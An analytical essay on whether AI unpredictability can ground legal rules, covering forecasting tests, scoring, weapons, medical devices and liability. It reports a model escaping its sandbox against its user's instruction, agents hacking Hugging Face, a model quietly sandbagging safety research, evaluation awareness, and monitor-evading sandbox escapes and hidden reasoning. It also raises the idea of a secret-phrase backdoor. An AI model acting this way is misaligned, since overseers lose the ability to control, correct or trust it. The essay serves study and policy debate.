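People often say afterwards that they saw a result coming, so before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. This is unusually good evidence that a model's behavior can be hard for developers to predict, since the researchers answered before they knew which results were real. The evidence is limited, though, because they weren't GPT-4o's developers working with all their tools, and they didn't have weeks to run experiments first.

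Models have also surprised developers who had all their tools available. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on one problem for a very long time. The model had gone through the usual tests, but staff who used it internally saw failures that those tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, the model was trying to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models in the same position had given up. OpenAI's tests were designed for models that stop when they hit an obstacle, so a developer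 who extrapolated from those models would have expected the sandbox to contain this one.

The company turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones low in severity. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. In the same month, other OpenAI agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

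OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a less dramatic surprise. Staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when it helped with safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks with two different descriptions. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as research to make models more capable.

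An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so its results gave OpenAI no reason to expect one in the newer model. The newer model's gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts the model had about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI has not found the exact cause. It can now measure how often this model does this, but without knowing the cause it has little basis for predicting whether its next model will do the same.

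### When the model knows it is a test

Most forecasts of a model's behaviour assume that it will act in use as it did in testing. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognise a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, because it may then behave differently during the test, as a driver may keep to the speed limit only when an examiner is in the car.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If a developer runs 1,000 tests of a similar model and sees no bad behaviour, but the model suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. At 95 percent confidence, 40 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent, whereas 1,000 would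 rule out any rate above 0.3 percent.

That is the worst case, in which suspicion of being tested completely changes what the model does. A model can also suspect a test and behave no differently. The developer usually doesn't know how much difference the suspicion made. She can try to make tests more realistic or build them from records of real work, but a model that is better at spotting tests will also be better at spotting these.

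Developers have also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which lets a person or a second model read the plan and step in. AISI reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. A monitor that reads the working can't predict an action the model planned without writing anything down.

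The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The tested version had its safeguards off and explicit instructions to escape, so these figures show what the model can do rather than how often it would try.

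In May 2026, AISI described how the properties that oversight depends on were likely to weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties weakened faster than AISI had expected. Like the people who extended METR's trend, AISI predicted the direction of change correctly but misjudged some of its speed.

### Looking inside the model

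Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. If they could read the model's rules from its parameters, developers could work out what it would do in situations they had never tested, but researchers are a long way from that. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce and that his team would shift towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

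Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools also give developers less than a forecast would. Knowing that a model is thinking about being tested helps a developer interpret that test, but it doesn't let her predict what the model will do next month with a different user.

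Interpretability has been more useful for prediction once somebody has found the problem. Betley's result surprised experts in February 2025. By June, OpenAI researchers had looked inside models with the same fault and found a pattern of internal activity, associated with a "toxic persona", that developers could use to predict whether a model would show the wider misbehaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers could also mostly correct a faulty model with a few hundred harmless examples.

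### What developers can forecast now

Developers still can't reliably predict an individual decision on a new prompt, unless the question has a right answer and they have many results from the same model. Overseers usually don't need such a prediction.

Developers can often forecast how frequently a model will show a behaviour if they have named the behaviour, the model isn't changing and its users resemble the people in the test. Even then, the forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten. Forecasts are much less reliable for the next model, which can show behaviours its predecessor didn't, such as GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, makes the rates less trustworthy even for the model the developers tested.

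Testing cannot establish a limit on what a frontier model will do for every possible input. Developers have to set that limit by restricting what the model can access. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to do this, but it failed because the developers had not predicted how long the model would keep looking for a way out. Withholding a connection to a system safely limits a chatbot, but when an agent can write code and search for weaknesses, the limit depends partly on how well developers predict the agent's ability.

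These findings support the claim that some machines do things even careful developers don't expect, but they don't divide machines neatly into predictable and unpredictable ones. Developers can forecast a model's loss almost exactly and still discover some of its conduct by accident. If a statute required only that developers be able to predict their system, a company could cite its loss forecast as evidence that it can. The statute would have to name the harmful behaviours whose rates the company must forecast, but some of the worst surprises so far were behaviours that nobody had listed.

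## Whether a regulator could measure unpredictability

A law based on developer unpredictability would need a way to measure it that doesn't depend on the developer's word. An illustrative procedure, built on the standard theory of scoring forecasts, might work like this:

1. The regulator lists the behaviours that matter, such as giving dangerous medical advice, and fixes a method for recognising each one.
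2. The developer freezes a version of the system, so that nobody can change it during the test.
3. The regulator chooses situations that the developer has not seen. The developer's staff read them in a monitored room, without access to the system, and forecast how often it will do each listed thing in each situation.
4. The regulator seals the forecasts. An outside body then runs the system many times in every situation and records what it does.
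5. The outside body compares the forecasts with the observed rates.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes a simpler version for a licensing system, in which the developer answers yes or no to whether the model will succeed at each task. If the developer's answers were little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. Predicted rates suit AI systems better than yes-or-no answers, because the same system may behave differently each time.

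### Scoring the forecasts

A standard measure of the distance between forecast and observed rates is:

gap = (1/N) × Σ over situations [ Σ over outcomes p × log₂(p/q) ]

N is the number of situations. For each outcome in each situation, p is the observed rate and q is the forecast. The outcomes must not overlap and must cover everything the system might do, so the list needs an entry for "none of these". The logarithm converts the ratio p/q into bits, so an outcome that happened twice as often as the developer forecast scores one bit. Multiplying by p then gives common outcomes more weight. The gap is zero if every forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise.

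Suppose a developer forecasts that a chatbot will refuse a certain request 99 percent of the time, and it refuses 90 percent of the time. The refusals contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.99), or about −0.12. The developer expected the chatbot to answer 1 percent of the time and it answered 10 percent of the time, so the answers contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.01), or about 0.33. The gap between the forecast and the chatbot's behavior is the sum, about 0.21 bits.

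Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and its developer gives heads a probability of one half. Both ratios are then 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the gap is zero. Randomness alone therefore doesn't make a system unpredictable on this measure.

A perfect forecast of a fair coin gets a gap near zero only if the outside body runs each situation many times. After a single toss, the observed rate of heads is either 0 or 100 percent, so even a perfect forecast gets a gap of one bit. After 100 tosses, chance alone still produces an average gap of about 0.007 bits, so the regulator has to allow for some noise.

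The formula also discourages vague forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. The gap has this property. A developer who hedges by forecasting 50 percent for something that happens 1 percent of the time gets a gap of 0.92 bits, more than four times the chatbot developer's gap.

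### What OpenAI's forecasts show

The closest attempt comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved with real users.

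Across three models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, yet its gap is only about 0.001 bits, about 1/200 of the gap for the chatbot's refusals. The formula gives rare outcomes little weight, even though the rarest harms may be the most serious. A regulator could fix this by setting a separate limit for each serious harm, such as an observed rate no more than three times the forecast. Williams and colleagues mostly report errors as ratios for a similar reason.

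They also compared their forecasts with the guess that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. Their method did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer can therefore appear to predict well by copying the previous model's figures as long as little changes, and a regulator learns most from the behaviours that did change.

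The study is also a good reason to have an outsider keep the forecasts and do the arithmetic. The researchers revised their forecasts more than six weeks after first registering them, when GPT-5.4 was already in use, though nobody on the team had yet looked at the results. They later found that they had mistyped a rate for the earlier model. Before the corrections, their method was slightly better on average than the simple guess, and afterward it was slightly worse. The researchers disclosed all of this, but a company whose duties depended on the result might not.

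*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores predictability on exam questions. It pairs each language model with a second program, called an assessor, that estimates the chance of a correct answer before the model sees the question. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

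They measure the share of questions on which the assessor can keep the model's errors below a chosen level. They don't rank models on predictability alone, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable and would come first. The same problem would arise in law, since a chatbot that always gave dangerous advice would have a gap of zero if its developer had forecast that advice.

### Whose forecast, and with what help?

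How unpredictable a system appears depends on who makes the forecast, so the law has to specify who that is. The engineers who trained a model may know things that the company's lawyers don't. The simplest rule is to let the company choose its forecasters and treat their forecast as the company's own. The forecasters should have a fixed period, perhaps a month, because a forecast that takes a year comes too late for oversight.

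The law also has to specify which tools the forecasters may use. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a 2023 forum post, proposed that developers be required to predict a model's next-token probabilities on prompts supplied by the government, without running the model. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems' outputs equally well. The author thought that even a tiny two-layer model would probably fail this test without serious effort, and later withdrew the proposal.

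It doesn't matter much for oversight whether developers learn a system's rate of harm by understanding its parameters or by running it on thousands of similar cases, so the law should not depend on which method they use. Developers should therefore be free to test their system on anything except the situations the regulator has chosen.

Forecasters should also be free to use AI. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) treats forecasting as a skill that can be trained, for example by learning to estimate from one run how consistent a model's answers would be if it were asked again. But AI forecasts need checking too. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models read the logs of their own runs and forecast how their work would score on hidden cases. Every model was too optimistic on average, by 13 to 40 points, even though the instructions had asked about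 the main risk. If the sealed forecast is the company's own, the company bears the consequences of trusting a bad forecaster.

A comparison group could expose a company that has not tried to predict its system. Chan suggests comparing the developer with an independent control group that has only basic information about the model. A regulator could also give a second group the same access as the developer. If the second group correctly predicts what a simple program will decide and the developer doesn't, the developer has been careless. The extra duties aren't needed for such a program, but the developer may deserve a penalty.

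When one company builds on another's model, as the pharmacy did, the laboratory that trained the model has the tools and experts, but only the company using it knows what its customers ask. Predictions based on other people's conversations are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

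The company that deploys a system should probably make the forecast for that use, and the laboratory should have to give the company access and test results. The laboratory should make a separate forecast for the model it sells. Otherwise each could blame the other for a wrong forecast.

### Which situations, and what if nobody listed the behaviour?

A company that chose its own test situations would choose easy ones. A random sample of real conversations is harder to manipulate, but OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. After the company removed personal details, a regulator could draw the sample and supervise the test runs on the company's own computers. This would also avoid sending a valuable model to a government office.

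Ordinary conversations contain few attacks, so the regulator needs a second set of situations in which hired experts try to make the system misbehave. The developer would forecast how often the experts succeed. The two sets need separate scores, because in a combined score, accurate forecasts on thousands of ordinary questions could hide a bad forecast about attacks.

Agents are harder to test because an unreleased agent might cause real damage if the outside body let it work on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the responses of the files and services that the agent tried to use. When the simulating model had access to the original code and records of past responses, a model judging pairs of real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without the code and records, it did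 so 11.6 percent of the time.

To catch behaviour that nobody listed, the regulator can add an entry for "any other serious harm" and have reviewers look for it without telling them what to expect. Williams and colleagues did something similar with about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If their audit reliably detects any kind that appears at least ten times, they can be 95 percent confident that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

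A test of a million conversations is too small to reliably catch rarer disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* adds that success at predicting behaviour in tests may not carry over to the cases that matter most, such as a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. It calls for standards based on the worst case instead of the average. That objection is right about catastrophes, and a good score should never excuse a developer from limiting what a system can access.

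### How companies would game the test

If unpredictability brings extra duties, companies will want to look as though they can predict their systems. Bank regulation, which already scores companies on their own forecasts, shows what is likely to happen. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of an international standard, a bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If the estimate is accurate, that means two or three times in 250 trading days.

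Up to four such days put the bank in a green zone. Five to nine put it in an amber zone, where it must hold more capital against losses, and ten or more put it in a red zone, where its supervisor may stop it using its own model. Three zones are more sensible than a single cutoff, because luck affects the count. A bank with an accurate model has exactly five bad days in 6.7 percent of such periods, according to the Basel Committee, and it has five or more in about 11 percent.

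*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that large banks in the US, Europe and Canada still gamed the rules between 2002 and 2013. On average, a bank's losses exceeded its forecast 0.54 times a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate forecasts would produce. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its forecast 1.17 more times in the following quarter. A low forecast let the bank hold less capital immediately, while any penalty came later. The forecasts were least informative when the financial system was under stress, which was when regulators needed them most.

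An AI company would be similarly tempted to understate the harm it expects if a low forecast helped it release a product. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the company cares more about its score than about what it gains from the forecast itself. The penalty for a forecast that proves too low therefore has to come soon and exceed the value of an early release. Chan warns that punishing low forecasts more heavily would encourage companies to exaggerate the danger, and suggests also judging the reasoning behind each forecast.

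A company might also train the system to be predictable only during the test. A commenter on the 2023 forum post compared this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A developer could make a model behave simply unless a prompt contained a secret phrase that the government didn't know. Using real conversations in the test helps here as well. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Replies to resampled conversations looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. Scoring the same forecasts again after release would be a stronger protection, because a company that had hidden some of the system's behaviour would then have to hide it from its customers too.

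A developer can have a good forecasting record without being able to predict what its system will decide in a particular case. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a weather forecaster who says "30 percent" every day will be right on average, but she can't tell anyone which days to carry an umbrella. More generally, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that many tests that rarely reject a correct forecaster can also be passed by somebody who knows nothing about the process being forecast. A regulator could partly address this by scoring situations separately where the behaviour is common enough, and by sealing every forecast before the first run so that nobody can adjust to early results. Comparing the developer with a second group also makes bluffing harder.

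If unpredictability instead excuses a company from liability, the company gains by not testing, keeping no records and telling a court that nobody could have known. Barring that defence removes the main reward for doing so. The rules should also treat a missing forecast as a failed one. Under existing banking rules, if a bank can't produce its loss estimate for a day, that day counts against it.

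### Systems that leave the scope

A system could leave the law's scope without changing. Suppose the pharmacy first forecast that its chatbot would give dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, then studied it for a year and learned that the rate was 1 in 200. The pharmacy's next forecast would be correct and the gap would disappear, although customers would be in as much danger as before.

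Some duties, such as close monitoring and a slow release, exist because nobody knows what a system will do. They should end once the developer can predict its decisions, and the prospect of ending them gives the developer a reason to learn. Other duties exist because the system is dangerous, and predicting the harm is no reason to lift them. The pharmacy now knows about the harm and has less excuse for it. A system should therefore leave the law's scope only if the forecasts are accurate and the forecast rate of serious harm is acceptably low.

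A good score should also expire. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though changes to the instructions OpenAI gave the models may explain some of this. Under the banking rules, a trading desk that loses the right to use its own model because the model leaves out important risks can regain it only with good current results and a satisfactory record over the previous 12 months. An AI law could similarly let systems leave its scope only slowly, but bring them back quickly after a surprise, a major update or a move to a new kind of user.

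### Cost, and whether it works as a definition

Counting training compute takes a few multiplications and the company's records. A forecasting test costs much more. To see about ten cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the outside body has to run a million conversations. If each reply cost one cent to generate and another cent to check for each of 20 behaviours, the test would cost $210,000. An agent might cost $10 a run, so 10,000 runs would cost $100,000 and still provide little information about behaviours rarer than 1 in 1,000. A company that spends $14 million or more on training can afford these tests, but most pharmacies can't.

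Chan raises the possibility that the money would be better spent on ordinary tests without forecasts. But the regulator has to run the system in either case, so asking for a forecast first adds fairly little to the cost, and it gives some evidence about whether the developer would also be right about situations that nobody tests. He also notes that prediction may be so hard that every developer does badly, in which case the scores would not help a regulator tell developers apart.

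Of Schuett's requirements, the criterion best meets flexibility, because it names no technique and would apply to whatever replaces today's neural networks. The basic idea is also easy to understand, though few people could interpret a gap of 0.21 bits. The criterion is only partly precise. Its score is a number, which fits the demand by Bezerra and colleagues for definitions in objective terms, but a company can't know its system's score until someone runs the test, and a second test might classify a borderline system differently.

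Unpredictability is impractical as a legal definition of AI because a regulator would have to test every system, even payroll programs and spreadsheets, to find out which ones the law covered. The regulator would first have to select systems by criteria that are easier to check, such as whether a system learned its behaviour from data, accepts open-ended inputs and can do serious harm. It could then use a sealed forecast to decide which of those systems need closer oversight.

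## Predictability as a legal requirement instead of a definition

Whether weapons law or medical device rules cover a product depends on some property other than its predictability. Once a product is covered, the people responsible for it must show that they can predict what it will do. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for many of the unexpected harms their products cause.

### Weapons

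Under the law of war, armed forces must aim their attacks at military targets and may not use weapons whose effects they can't limit. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a site for soldiers, explains that armed forces can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably predict how it will function in a given situation. Weapons that learn are especially worrying because they follow rules nobody wrote.

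The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Because this definition is based on autonomy, it includes weapons that do exactly what their makers expect. In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It wanted limits on the rest, such as on their types of target and the area and duration of their use.

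In March 2026 the committee was still asking for a ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC (2026) cites as precedents the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers, both of which governments adopted before armies had used the weapons widely.

The person who most needs to predict what an autonomous weapon will do is its user. In a paper for UN talks, the ICRC (2019) said that the consequences of using these weapons are unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and when the attack will happen. An anti-vehicle mine is an old example. Its engineers know what weight will set it off, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know whether a tank or a school bus will drive over it.

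The committee's proposal therefore covers a weapon's use as well as its design. A weapon that attacks anything resembling a warship may be predictable enough for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, but not for a week near a busy port. A commander can make the weapon's effects easier to predict by restricting when and where it operates, without changing the machine.

It is hard to decide how much prediction is enough. When the committee announced its position, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The choice between "and" and "or" could also matter, since the 2021 wording has "understood, predicted and explained", while the 2026 wording has "or explained". Suppose a targeting system misidentifies 1 vehicle in 1,000, a rate its makers have measured carefully,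 but nobody can explain the individual mistakes. Read strictly, the 2021 wording would ban this system, while the 2026 wording might ban only weapons that fail all three tests. The committee probably meant the same thing both times, but a treaty would have to specify whether failing one test is enough for a ban.

No such treaty is close. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 review conference, the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

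*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened a plan, backed by a clear majority, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still included a commitment to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open. The deleted mention of prohibitions would have covered the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

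The United States already imposes a similar requirement on its own forces. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, whether or not they contain AI. Before using such a weapon, the department must test it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and show that it works as expected. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get input from the operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the department must test it again.

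The rule about breaking off an attack is useful because nobody has to foresee every way the attack could go wrong. But it works only if the weapon detects that something has gone wrong, and a badly trained one may not. The directive also leaves the Defense Department to judge its own weapons. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review when there is an urgent military need.

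### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a particular version of a medical device. The maker normally needs a new authorisation before changing it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for companies that want to retrain their software every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker states in advance how the device may change, and can then make those changes without asking the agency each time.

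For devices that use AI, the FDA's guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners:

1. The description names the change, which is retraining on images from new scanners. It doesn't mention children, so the company can't use the plan to extend the software to them.
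2. The protocol specifies where the new scans come from, how the company will retrain the software, and which scans it will keep back for testing. It also sets a minimum result. For example, each new version must catch at least 92 percent of strokes and wrongly flag no more than 10 percent of healthy scans.
3. The assessment deals with what could go wrong, such as a new version that is better on new scanners but worse on old ones.

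If a retrained version catches only 90 percent of strokes, the company can't release that version under the plan, but it can keep selling the old one, retrain again or apply for a new authorisation.

The company has to forecast a minimum success rate and keep to a limit on what will change. It doesn't have to predict the new parameters or which scans the next version will get wrong. If the forecast fails, patients are still using a version that passed. The company loses some time and money, but it has little reason to hide the result and can learn from it.

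The law Congress passed covers medical devices in general, so a maker does not need to decide whether its product is AI before proposing a plan. A product falls under the FDA's authority mainly because of its medical purpose.

This arrangement would be difficult to copy for a general-purpose model. The stroke software does one task, and doctors can eventually establish the right answer for each scan. A frontier developer would have to list the ways its next model may differ from the last, and might miss the important ones. OpenAI would have had no reason to mention in such a plan that GPT-6 Astra might quietly do worse work on safety research. A plan also covers only changes that the maker intends, but even a frozen version can start failing because a hospital has begun to treat different patients.

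### Products that keep learning

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies after a product has hurt somebody. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

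Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. According to one of the directive's recitals, which help courts interpret it, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable.

Suppose a robot lawnmower learns quicker routes around a garden. Eight months after the sale, it starts to cut across a path and injures a child. The manufacturer can truthfully say that nobody programmed or predicted the route. Under the directive, that is a weak defence, because the company chose to sell a mower that could change its route.

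Manufacturers do have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. A company escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The defence is narrower than it sounds:

- The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. A company that didn't read the research can't rely on its own ignorance.
- The relevant period includes any time during which the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance by sending it updates. If researchers publish the flaw a year after the sale and the company can still fix it, the defence probably fails.
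- Member states may, under certain conditions, remove the defence for some or all products.

The first of these offers an answer to "unpredictable to whom?" The standard is what the state of knowledge made it possible to predict, so two companies that sell the same mower at the same time get the same result, however much effort each put into forecasting.

Much still depends on how courts describe the defect, which they have yet to decide. If the defect is the mower's tendency to cross that path in its eighth month, perhaps nobody could have discovered it. If it is the mower's ability to learn routes through places where nobody has tested it, any competent engineer could have. The recital favours the broader description. Under that description, the defence would rarely help the maker of a product that keeps learning, because everyone knows such products can surprise people.

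The directive makes manufacturers pay for many unexpected harms, which gives them a reason to forecast what their systems will do but doesn't require anyone to do so. It compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a hospital whose scheduling agent wastes a million euros can't claim under it. Compensation also doesn't help anyone stop a system in time.

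### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The difference between the kind of harm and the particular act also matters in a California lawsuit. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

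The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares), and no court has ruled on the case. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

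The state can call the attack foreseeable even if OpenAI's engineers did not foresee it, because courts do not generally ask whether a defendant could have predicted an accident in detail. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car hit a man in a telephone booth in a shop's car park, beside a busy road. He had seen the car coming but couldn't get the door open in time. Nobody could have predicted which driver would hit the booth or when, but the California Supreme Court held that people need only be able to foresee the general character of the harm, "not its precise nature or manner of occurrence". A jury could decide that a car hitting a booth in that position was foreseeable, especially as a car had hit an earlier booth there.

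That was a negligence case and the suit against OpenAI is not an ordinary negligence claim, but the same reasoning applies to the state's allegation. OpenAI could have known that agents in hacking tests sometimes get out even if it couldn't predict which company its agents would attack, or how. If the state proves that many of the 80 incidents happened before the July attack and resembled it, they would be evidence that the attack was foreseeable, as the earlier accident at the booth was in the negligence case. Later incidents would not show what the company could have foreseen.

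OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri defended the company by saying that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it also suggests that this kind of harm was well known. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described the company's large training runs as experiments and wrote that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". A developer that says this in public would struggle to argue later that a surprise was unforeseeable, because the opposing lawyer would reply that it should have prepared for one.

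Foreseeability can be taken too far, because any accident is foreseeable under a description as vague as "AI might do something harmful." A fair test is whether the company could have used the description to choose precautions. If it could foresee that agents in hacking tests may escape and attack outside computers, it could cut off internet access and watch the agents closely. The vague description doesn't point to any particular precaution, so a company should not be liable merely because it could have foreseen that much.

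Bonta also rejected the conclusion of the philosophical argument about a responsibility gap. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said (quoted in Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a more moderate position. He thinks AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not protect them (quoted with approval in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under that standard, a developer who took every reasonable precaution would not be liable for unexpected harm, but under the EU directive it might be.

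### A limit on frontier training

The newest proposal would apply a similar requirement before a model exists. In the November 2026 essay where he published OpenAI's pretraining loss, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on loss "and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as having a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

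*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.1 and 2.0. At the rate METR estimated for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

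Because developers can forecast loss, a company would know before paying for a large training run whether the model was likely to cross the limit. Developers can't forecast which abilities will appear once a model crosses it. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. The milestone is meant to address this problem more through monitoring than prediction, because developers who can't work out beforehand what a model will do need to be able to see what it is doing.

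In December, Kaplan welcomed the idea but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets them out.

Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had made a similar complaint about laws on frontier AI, which largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the way to better models just as companies were turning to reasoning.

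A developer could also cheat easily by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as capable as before. Ivanov's blog post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text that contains one. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss is infinite, however capable it is.

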